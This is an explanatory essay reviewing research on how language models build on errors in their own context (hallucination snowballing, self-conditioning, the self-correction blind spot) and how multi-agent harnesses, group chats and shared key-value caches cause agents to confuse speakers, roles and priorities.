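In *How Language Model Hallucinations Can Snowball*, Zhang, Press and colleagues (2023) described how one false statement by a model can lead to others, a process they called snowballing. They wrote 500 yes/no questions of each of three kinds for the model to answer: whether a number was prime, whether any US senator had represented a certain state and attended a certain college, and whether a list of flights connected two cities.

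ChatGPT and GPT-4 answered "Yes" or "No" with their first token more than 95% of the time, before doing any of the work that the question required. ChatGPT was right 40% of the time and GPT-4 only 17%. After a wrong answer, they went on to justify it. GPT-4 said that 9,677 wasn't prime, for example, because it equalled 13 × 745. (The product is 9,685.)

The researchers then asked each model, in a new session, about the false claims in its justifications. ChatGPT identified 67% of its false claims as incorrect, and GPT-4 identified 87%. The models had therefore written many statements that they would have rejected if asked about them separately.

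Some of this apparent recognition could be guessing bias. For the prime numbers, the correct answer to every follow-up question was "no", so a model that favoured "no" would seem to recognise its mistakes. But both models often wrongly answered "yes" to the original questions about flights, so a general preference for "no" is unlikely to explain all of the apparent recognition.

Asking the models to think step by step reduced the errors. They answered every senator question correctly, and were wrong on at most 10% of the prime-number questions and 30% of the flight questions. GPT-4's remaining wrong answers usually contained a false claim that it could recognise as false in a new session.

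Snowballing follows from how a model produces text. If x is the question and a is the first word of the answer, the model generates the rest of the reply from P(rest | x, a). After "No", a reason for "No" is more probable than an argument for "Yes". Snowballing can therefore occur without the model forgetting that it wrote the first word or mistaking that word for a fact that someone else supplied.

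*Why and How LLMs Hallucinate* (2025) treats false premises in a user's question and snowballing as the same kind of problem. In both cases, words already in the context strengthen the association with a wrong continuation.

### Errors in earlier turns

A longer conversation gives a model more chances to make mistakes. If it completes each step correctly with probability p, and the steps are independent, it completes t steps without error with probability pᵗ. At p = 0.99, this probability falls to one half after about 69 steps. Sinha, Arun and colleagues (2025) found in *The Illusion of Diminishing Returns* that models did worse than this, because p fell as a task went on.

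The models' task was to keep a running total. A dictionary at the start gave each word a value between −99 and 99, and in each turn the user named a word whose value the model had to add. The researchers counted a turn as correct if the model added the new value correctly to its previous total, even if that total was wrong.

To test whether the decline came from the growing length of the context, the researchers rewrote the models' earlier answers so that a chosen share were wrong. Accuracy at turn 100 fell as that share increased, although the length stayed about the same, an effect the researchers call self-conditioning. Very large models such as Kimi K2 and DeepSeek-V3 were nearly perfect after 100 turns of correct history but still became less accurate when the history contained errors.

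One explanation is that models learn from the examples in their context. A model can pick up a task from a few correct answers, and it may pick up a habit of answering wrongly in the same way. The model need not be confused about who wrote the wrong answers, since it could learn the same habit from somebody else's.

Qwen3 models that reasoned before answering did not show the effect. Their accuracy at turn 100 stayed about the same even when all the earlier answers were wrong. Reinforcement learning may have trained them to produce a correct result instead of a likely continuation. The software also removed their earlier reasoning, and their new reasoning didn't refer to their previous answers. Telling other models to think step by step did not remove the effect.

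Two other remedies had mixed results. Keeping only the most recent turns in the context helped, but this is practical only if the model no longer needs the earlier ones. Asking models to check their previous answers helped some Gemma models at first, but the checks used up their context. The Qwen reasoning models gained almost nothing, partly because they made new arithmetic errors while checking.

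Sinha and colleagues also read annotated failures from three sets of more realistic agent tasks and estimated that 20% to 48% resembled self-conditioning. The estimate is rough because an agent that keeps repeating a failed search may be unable to find a better approach, whether or not its earlier failures are in its context.

### A wrong number in the model's own turn

Serval (2026), in *Context Injection and Long-Horizon Reliability*, used an even simpler task, in which Qwen3-8B numbered a series of records without reasoning first. Left alone, it made no counting errors in 8,000 steps. Serval then raised the number in one of the model's lines by ten before adding the line to the history. In all 20 runs, the model continued from the wrong number and was still ten too high 16 to 20 steps later.

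In another set of runs, Serval put a reminder of the correct count before every later message. The model returned to the correct count within two steps each time. A single reminder was less reliable. In a related experiment, irrelevant text before each message caused counting errors in 15 runs. Serval gave one reminder after the first error, but in five of those runs the model never returned to the correct count.

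The task behind the first result requires the model to carry its own count forward. Adding one to its last number is the sensible way to do this, so it would be unfair to call the result a failure of judgment.

### Does one false claim cause the next?

Factual prose has no running total that would carry an error forward. In *Reliability Scales Inversely*, Chakrabarti (2026) studied long answers that four Qwen3 models wrote on open-ended topics without reasoning first. A Claude model with web search judged whether evidence supported each claim. The table shows how often a claim was unsupported, depending on whether the claim before it was supported. It includes only answers with both supported and unsupported claims, to reduce the effect of topics on which a model had no information.

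| Parameters | After a supported claim | After an unsupported claim | Ratio |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.6 billion | 74% | 80% | 1.08 |
| 1.7 billion | 48% | 68% | 1.40 |
| 4 billion | 39% | 60% | 1.54 |
| 8 billion | 29% | 50% | 1.71 |

The larger models made fewer unsupported claims, but the ratio rose with size, and Chakrabarti concludes that mistakes snowball faster in bigger models. The ratio exaggerates this trend. The smallest model makes an unsupported claim 74% of the time even after a supported one, so its ratio couldn't exceed 1.35. Odds have no such ceiling, and the table's figures imply that an unsupported claim multiplies the odds of another by about 1.4 in the smallest model and by 2.3 to 2.5 in the other three. There is little sign of a steady increase among those three.

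The results were also less regular in a smaller test in which the models always chose the most probable token. The ratio was highest at 4 billion parameters, though it was above 1 for every model.

The table doesn't show that one false claim causes the next. If an answer covers a musician's famous albums and then their obscure childhood, several claims about the childhood could be wrong only because the model knows little about it.

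Chakrabarti also used a stronger model to intervene while the models were writing. The software compared the two models' probabilities for each possible next token and made a token less likely if their disagreement about it was far from average. Doing this only between one unsupported claim and the next prevented 21% to 60% of the second unsupported claims.

The intervention shows that a better-informed model can steer the text back towards the facts. But the first false claim stayed in the context throughout, so the experiment can't measure how much it contributed to the second. The running-total experiment is better evidence of cause and effect because the researchers directly changed the errors in the history.

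### The self-correction blind spot

A model may also leave an error uncorrected without adding to it. In *Self-Correction Bench* (2025, since revised), Tsui compared how models treat the same error in a user's message and in their own turn.

In the simplest example, the user asks for the sum of 1 and 1. In one version, the software starts the assistant's reply with "The answer is 3", and the model ends its turn there. In the other version, the same sentence follows the question in the user's message, and the model replies that the answer is 2. The model can evidently work out the correct sum in both cases.

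Tsui measures the difference as

blind spot = 1 − A(own) / A(user),

where A(own) is how often the model reaches the right answer when the error is in its own turn, and A(user) is how often it does so when the error is in the user's message. Llama 3.1 8B scored 13.6% and 79.7% on simple questions, so its blind spot was 1 − 0.136/0.797, or about 83%. Across 14 open models that didn't reason first, the average was 64.5%.

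Adding the word "Wait" after the error in the model's turn reduced the average blind spot by 89.3%. The next table shows how often the models reached the right answer.

| Where the error appears | Simple questions | School mathematics | Harder mathematics |
|---|---|---|---|
| The model's turn | 50% | 18% | 20% |
| The user's message | 91% | 88% | 62% |
| The model's turn, followed by "Wait" | 96% | 80% | 50% |

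These figures don't estimate how often models in ordinary use overlook errors they could correct, because Tsui supplied the errors. In a further test, Tsui used mistakes that small models had made themselves and left uncorrected. When those mistakes appeared in a user message, the models reached the right answer only 4% to 11% of the time. The models probably couldn't have corrected many of the mistakes, whoever seemed to have made them.

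The two versions also differ in more than the role marker. In one, the model continues a reply that already contains an answer, while in the other it starts a new reply to somebody else's answer. A turn often ends after an answer, so the model may stop for that reason rather than because it trusts its own words more. The word "Wait" makes stopping much less likely. Tsui acknowledges that the experiment can't separate role from turn position, and limits the conclusion to conversational role, not authorship.

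Tsui calculated the average difference in activations between the two versions and shifted the model's state towards the user version. This raised Llama 3.1 8B's accuracy on school mathematics from 2% to 26%, while a random change of the same size had almost no effect. But the calculated difference reflects both role and position, so either could still be responsible for the improvement. "Wait" hardly changed the activations in this direction, so it seems to work in another way.

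Training data may explain the blind spot. Tsui found that in several ordinary training sets, at least half the examples contained no words such as "Wait" or "However", which often introduce a correction. Reasoning examples contained many. Llama 3.1 8B's blind spot shrank by 76% after training on 5,306 reasoning examples, and most reasoning models had little or none. The leading assistants now usually reason before they answer, so the 64.5% average is a poor guide to their behavior.

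### A second look in a fresh context

If models correct other people's errors more readily, users could paste a finished piece of work into a new conversation and ask for a review. Song (2026), in *Cross-Context Review*, tested this with Claude Opus 4.6. The model produced 30 programs, technical documents and presentation scripts, and each received five deliberate errors. Song then compared four kinds of review, using a score that combines precision (P, the share of reported problems that were among the planted errors) and recall (R, the share of planted errors found):

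F1 = 2PR / (P + R).

| Review | Average F1 |
|---|---|
| New session with only the work | 28.6% |
| One review in the original session | 27.1% |
| New session with the work and the original instructions | 23.8% |
| Second review in the original session | 21.7% |

Across all the runs, the only condition that the new session clearly beat was a second review in the original session. Its lead over a single review in the original session could easily be due to chance. The first version of the paper claimed wider advantages, but Song withdrew those claims after finding that the advantages came from the first run. Song also excluded one set of results because its records might not have been the model's unedited output.

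Even the remaining result is hard to interpret, because the reviews in new sessions were in English and those in the original session were in Korean. Using English may have helped the model to review, but it may also have lowered the score, because the scoring program compared the model's findings with Korean descriptions of the errors.

If the blind spot strongly affected deliberate reviews, a review in a new session should have beaten a single review in the original session more clearly. Explicitly asking a model to look for errors may already overcome much of its tendency to stop after giving an answer. A new session also removes the conversation that led to the work, so any advantage could come from that rather than from a change in who seems to have written the work.

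### Is this the same as imagination inflation?

People and models can both take something as true because they produced it. But imagination inflation depends on losing track of the source, whereas a model can build on its error even when the error is clearly its own. In Serval's experiment, the wrong number appeared in the model's own turn, and the model relied on it, as one should rely on one's own running count. GPT-4 could likewise defend its "No" about a prime number without attributing that answer to the user.

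The blind spot fits the comparison even less well, because a model that treats the same error differently in the user's role and its own must be responding to some difference between them. If the role itself is responsible, a model that mistook its own error for the user's would be more likely to correct it. In a person with imagination inflation, however, confusion about the source causes the error.

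The parallel is closer when a model's context no longer shows that a claim was only a guess. Suppose the draft-checking assistant writes in its reasoning that the errors are probably deliberate. The harness later replaces the conversation with a summary that includes the sentence "The errors are deliberate." The assistant might mistake its own guess for something the user had confirmed. None of these experiments tested such a case.

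### An experiment that would separate the two

Researchers could plant a false claim, such as "the file has 40 lines", in an earlier, completed turn, either as a guess by the assistant or as the result of a tool call. The same user message would follow in both versions, and the model would then do a task that depended on the number of lines. In separate copies of the conversation, researchers would ask the model where the number came from. They would also plant true claims, to test whether the model could still use good information or had come to distrust everything.

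Let c be the probability that the model mistakes its guess for a tool result. If it relies on tool results with probability T and on guesses that it recognises as its own with probability G, it relies on the planted guess with probability

R = cT + (1 − c)G.

Suppose T = 0.9, G = 0.6 and c = 0.2. Then R = 0.66. Removing the confusion would lower R only to 0.60, so the model would still rely on most of its wrong guesses.

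To test whether the confusion matters, researchers would need to change c without changing the claim. They could make the source clearer or less clear, or edit the internal mark of assistant-role text, as Li and colleagues did. If source confusion contributes, the model should rely on its guess more often when it is more likely to mistake that guess for a tool result. If its answers about the source change but its use of the claim doesn't, ordinary conditioning is the better explanation. The experiment would need a model that relies on tool results more than on its own guesses, because if T and G are equal, R stays the same however often the model mistakes a guess for a tool result.

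## What happens when several AI agents share one conversation?

A model's wrong guess can also end up in another model's context. Suppose three agents work on an article together: a writer, a checker and a publisher. The checker reports five errors, and the writer replies "leave them as they are". When the publisher decides whether to publish the article, it needs to attribute that instruction to the writer and not to the person the agents work for.

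Most chat templates have one assistant role and one user role. In each agent's context, the assistant role belongs to that agent, so everyone else has to share the user role. The table shows how a typical harness would present the same four remarks to each agent.

| Remark | Writer's context | Checker's context | Publisher's context |
|---|---|---|---|
| Person: "Publish this when it's ready" | User | User | User |
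| Checker: "I found five errors" | User, "[checker] said:" | Assistant | User, "[checker] said:" |
| Writer: "Leave them as they are" | Assistant | User, "[writer] said:" | User, "[writer] said:" |
| Publisher: "I'll publish it now" | User, "[publisher] said:" | User, "[publisher] said:" | Assistant |

The publisher's role markers show only that it didn't write the first three remarks. To tell the person from the writer, it has to rely on a name in brackets, which is ordinary text that anyone could type into a draft.

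Common software libraries work in roughly this way. Microsoft's AutoGen toolkit converts chat messages into user messages before a model reads them, according to its documentation page *autogen agentchat.messages*. Google's toolkit, ADK, adds a prefix like the one in the table. In *Is there a configuration to prevent ADK from sending previous agent output*, a developer complains that ADK added one agent's whole output to the history, although the developer had already put that agent's summary in the next agent's system prompt. A setting that should have prevented this removed the user's opening message instead. The second agent therefore read the summary twice, once as the other agent's words and once as the developer's, and no longer saw the user's request.

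### One record, a different view for each agent

A harness can avoid some of this confusion by storing the conversation without any chat roles and adding them separately for each agent. Luo and Laban (2026), in *SPASM*, call this egocentric context projection. The stored history is a list of pairs (s, c), where s is the speaker and c is what they said. When agent i is about to speak, the software keeps every c as it is and replaces each s with

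φᵢ(s) = SELF if s = i, and PARTNER if s ≠ i.

The usual alternative is to give both agents the same labelled transcript. If that transcript always labels one agent's words "assistant", the other agent reads its partner's words under the label that normally identifies its own.

Luo and Laban compared the two methods in conversations between a responder and a client with an invented personality and a problem. They looked for echoing, in which an agent drops its own role and talks like its partner. In one example, a client asked for help with its finances. Two turns later, it asked the responder, "Have you thought about creating a budget first?"

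Two people and an AI judge looked for echoing in conversations between three models. The people found no echoing in the conversations that used projection. The table shows the other results.

| Client | Responder | Shared transcript, people | Shared transcript, AI judge | Projection, AI judge |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4o-mini | GPT-4o-mini | 82% | 76% | 7% |
| GPT-4o-mini | DeepSeek-V3.2 | 63% | 64% | 24% |
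| GPT-4o-mini | Qwen-Plus | 57% | 52% | 6% |
| DeepSeek-V3.2 | GPT-4o-mini | 12% | 4% | 7% |
| DeepSeek-V3.2 | DeepSeek-V3.2 | 41% | 32% | 22% |
| DeepSeek-V3.2 | Qwen-Plus | 24% | 20% | 9% |
| Qwen-Plus | GPT-4o-mini | 9% | 8% | 3% |
| Qwen-Plus | DeepSeek-V3.2 | 33% | 22% | 13% |
| Qwen-Plus | Qwen-Plus | 19% | 16% | 7% |

Projection probably reduces echoing a lot, since even the AI judge found less of it in eight of the nine pairings. I'm less sure that projection eliminates it. With the shared transcript, people found more echoing than the judge did in eight pairings, yet with projection they rejected every case the judge flagged. They couldn't see the judge's verdicts, but Luo and Laban don't mention hiding which method had produced each conversation.

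For more than two agents, Luo and Laban suggest a separate label for each partner, such as PARTNER(writer) and PARTNER(checker). They didn't test this. With an ordinary chat template, the harness would still have to put both partners in the user role and write their names as text.

### Agents that take over their partner's job

Shekkizhar, Cosentino and colleagues (2025) ran the largest study of echoing, reported in *Echoing*. It consisted of more than 2,500 conversations, mostly between a customer agent and a seller agent, about hotel rooms, cars or industrial supplies. Each agent had its own instructions, tools and private goals.

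In one conversation, a hotel agent confirmed a booking for "Mr. Smith". The customer agent, acting for Mr. Smith, repeated the confirmation to the hotel and added, "We look forward to welcoming you to the Business Center Hotel!" In another, an agent whose job was to buy supplies sent the supplier a formal sales proposal with prices and delivery terms.

Echoing rates ranged from about 5% to 70%, depending on the model and the setting. Gemini 2.5 Flash's rate was above 60% in all three markets, while GPT-5's never exceeded 10%. GPT-4o echoed in 58% of car sales but only 17% of supply negotiations. Models that reasoned first echoed only slightly less often than the others (32.8% of conversations versus 37.7%), and more reasoning effort made no difference. These models are now old, so the rates may not apply to current ones.

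The rates also depend on the judge. GPT-4o, which did the main scoring, agreed with human reviewers on 91% of 150 conversations. But it found echoing in 28% of another sample, while three other models found it in 38% to 46%. The differences between the tested models are therefore more informative than the exact percentages.

A company that tracked only completed deals would miss the echoing. Shekkizhar and colleagues looked for it only in conversations that ended in a deal or another successful conclusion, which were about 93% of the total.

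Telling the customer agent that it wasn't responsible for the hotel's success reduced echoing in some models but didn't stop it. Making each agent state its role in a separate field before every message worked better, lowering the rate to 9%. That figure covers only GPT and Claude Sonnet models, because the Gemini models, some of which echoed most, couldn't reliably produce the required format. Comparing it with the 32.8% for all reasoning models would therefore be misleading.

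In another attempted remedy, the software added a reminder of the agent's identity to the end of its last message in the history every few turns. One customer agent kept talking like hotel staff and then copied the reminder into its next message. Because the developers had put their own words in the assistant role, the agent treated them as an example of how it wrote.

### Is echoing a source error?

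A person who unconsciously plagiarises claims as their own something that another person said. An echoing agent usually writes a new sentence that would suit its partner instead, and it could do this while correctly tracking who had said everything so far.

Luo and Laban's results suggest that confusion about speakers contributes to echoing, since they changed only how the history was presented. But correct labels don't seem to be enough to prevent it. Shekkizhar and colleagues' code for the failed reminder finds an agent's last message by looking for the assistant role, so their agents apparently echoed even with correctly labelled histories.

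Training is the other likely cause. Developers mostly train models to help customers rather than to play them. If agents were just mixing up the two speakers, we might expect customer and seller agents to echo about equally often, but customer agents did so more. Once an agent starts echoing, its partner may also adapt to it, which would reinforce the echoing.

One reasoning trace suggests a less obvious error, in which an agent confuses two outside sources. A Gemini customer agent wrote that "the user" wanted it to book a room with Wi-Fi, and then planned to report the details back to "the user". The Wi-Fi request had come from the agent's instructions, on behalf of the person it represented, but its next message was going to the hotel. The agent seems to have treated the person and the hotel as one user, which would explain why it started serving the hotel. But a trace isn't a reliable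 account of why a model acted, and Shekkizhar and colleagues think many of the traces rationalise decisions the model had already made.

Researchers could help settle this by asking a customer agent, after it has echoed, who offered the room at $140, but neither study included this test. If the agent correctly named the hotel, it would have lost its role without losing track of the speakers.

### Following a group of people

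Agents that join meetings or group chats also have to tell several people apart. *MP-Bench* (Shih, Kuan and colleagues, 2026) tests this with synthetic conversations between three people and an AI assistant. In one, three friends disagree about which continent has the most countries and ask the assistant who is right. In another, the assistant plays a word game in which it should speak only after a certain person. The table shows how Gemini 3.1 Pro did with different kinds of input.

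| What the model received | Named the right speaker | Spoke or stayed silent correctly in the game |
|---|---|---|
| Transcript without speaker labels | 27% | 49% |
| Transcript with labels such as "Speaker 1" | 94% | 98% |
| Audio | 78% | 53% |
| Chance | 33% | 50% |

The labels contained no names, so the model had to work out who was who from the conversation. It did this very well once it knew which remarks came from the same person. But the contrast between the first two rows is partly a result of selection, because Shih and colleagues kept only conversations and questions that a language model could solve with speaker information and not without it. The audio result is more informative. The voices were distinct and never overlapped, yet the model still couldn't tell when it was its turn. Of ten assistants designed for live speech, only one named the right speaker more often than chance,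 and it was right 37% of the time.

Speech models also rely more on the words than on the voice when they judge who is speaking. *HEAR Who Said What* (2026) used voice cloning to give some remarks to a different speaker without changing the words, and reports that models ignore the voice when the meaning suggests who is speaking. People do something similar when they attribute a legal opinion to the lawyer in the room. Content alone is a weak guide, though. In *Voices as Handles* (2026), GPT-5.6-terra read 120 unlabelled transcripts and counted the participants correctly in about 34% of them.

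Attribution gets harder as the number of speakers grows. *Omnilingual-MsASR* (2026) measures this in recordings with up to 20 speakers, using an error rate that counts a word as wrong if the model transcribes it incorrectly or assigns it to the wrong person. Gemini 3.7 Flash scored 0.39 with two speakers and 1.11 in the recordings with the most speakers. Scores can exceed 1 because a misattributed word counts twice, as missing from one speaker and extra for another. A 100-word transcript with every word correct but 20 assigned to the wrong person would score 0.40. The score doesn't separate attribution errors from transcription errors, but the share of speaking time that models assigned to the wrong person also tended to rise with the number of speakers.

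In a written group chat, the software records who sent each message, but an agent's memory system can lose this information. These systems typically extract facts from a long conversation and store them for later. Yang, Lai and colleagues (2026) found in *GroupMemBench* that the systems they tested keep a separate store for each user but don't use the speaker's identity to interpret what was said. If the writer wants short headlines and the checker wants long ones, a system designed for one user may treat the second preference as a correction of the first.

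The best memory system answered 46% of the questions correctly. A keyword search through the raw messages scored 43%, better than the other four memory systems. The scores are low partly because Yang and colleagues kept only questions that a simpler search-based system had failed, and they used an old, small model to build the memories. They don't report accuracy by number of speakers. Most errors occurred because the system failed to find the relevant message, which suggests that better reasoning after the search would not solve the problem.

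### When agents share internal states

Some newer systems let one model read another's internal state instead of its messages. As a model reads, it stores a key and a value for each token at each layer and uses them to attend to earlier text. A second copy of the model can attend to this key-value cache as it would to its own.

In *Mine or Yours?*, Xu (2026) tested whether one copy of a model, the receiver, can still tell what belongs to whom after reading the cache of another copy, its partner. Each copy first read its own card about choosing a delivery service. The cards could give the two copies different priorities, for example "fastest delivery" and "highest reliability". Both cards also gave the priority of Robin, a colleague who took no part, but only the partner's card mentioned a surcharge on Thursdays. The receiver then read the partner's cache and answered questions.

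The receiver always gave the right surcharge, so it had received the information. But when Xu asked which priority it had been assigned, it often gave its partner's. The table compares how often this happened with how often it happened when a short text message about the partner's decision was sent instead. Without any link, neither model ever made this error.

| How the information arrived | Qwen3-4B | Llama 3.1 8B |
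|---|---|---|
| Cache at the same positions as the receiver's own | 49.3% | 49.1% |
| Cache in front of the receiver's own | 5.0% | 43.4% |
| Unsigned text message | 14.6% | 0% |
| Signed text message | 0% | 0% |

These are internalizing errors, and the 49% rate is what we would expect if the receiver ignored ownership. Each priority belonged to the receiver as often as to the partner, so a receiver that always preferred "fastest delivery", for example, would be wrong about half the time. When Xu swapped the two priorities, the receiver still tended to choose the same one as before.

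The partner's name was already in the cache, because the card identified its owner by name. Changing the card's wording to "Participant Lambda was assigned..." made little difference. Llama also made no errors with unsigned text messages, so the signature can't be the only reason the text message worked. The message was also shorter and came after the receiver's own card.

### Why position matters

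A cache records each token's position in the sequence but does not separately record which agent it belonged to. In the first layout, the partner's 40th token had the same position number as the receiver's 40th. In the second, Xu renumbered the partner's tokens to come just before the receiver's first token, without changing their content. Existing systems use both layouts.

The move nearly eliminated the error in Qwen, even though the model still read the cache. Qwen gave the surcharge every time, and in a version of the test that gave the partner's cache double weight, the cache's share of attention fell only from 46% to 43%. The move also didn't make Qwen follow its own card whenever the two cards disagreed. When they stated different surcharges, the move cut Qwen's false claims about its priority from 54% to 8%, but Qwen still gave the partner's surcharge 42% of the time, down from 50%.

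Llama's results are harder to explain. After Xu moved the cache, Llama named the partner's priority in 6% of answers about which priority it was using now, but still in 43% of answers about which one it had been assigned. The move took the cache out of the receiver's positions and also put it further from the questions, so we can't tell from the experiments which change mattered.

### Fewer false claims without better attribution

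After the move, Qwen became worse at naming its partner's priority. Its correct answers fell from 17% to 13%, and it named Robin's priority instead in 74% of answers, up from 58%. Llama's correct answers also fell, from 41% to 32%. If Qwen had learned from the move whose priority was whose, it should have become better at this question. The move made the partner's priority a less likely answer to either question, much as a change in guessing bias would.

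Qwen's score on the question about the receiver's own priority rose from about 51% to 95%, but the model answered both questions correctly in only 11% of trials, up from 5%. A test that asked only about the receiver's own priority would have missed this.

The receiver couldn't report the problem either, because it could detect the link but not whose memory came through it. With the cache at double weight, Qwen reported that another participant's memory had been inserted into its own in 96% of answers when this was true, in 94% when the inserted memory was a copy of its own, and in 1% when there was no link.

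Xu tested two small models on artificial tasks, using a purpose-built link instead of a published system. Still, a negotiating agent that read its opponent's cache could adopt the opponent's priorities and sincerely report them as its client's. Xu recommends that systems keep a record, outside the model, of where each cache came from. The harness would then have a record of whose cache it had passed on, but the receiving model could still confuse the two sides' priorities, so Xu suggests using a signed text message when that confusion must be avoided.
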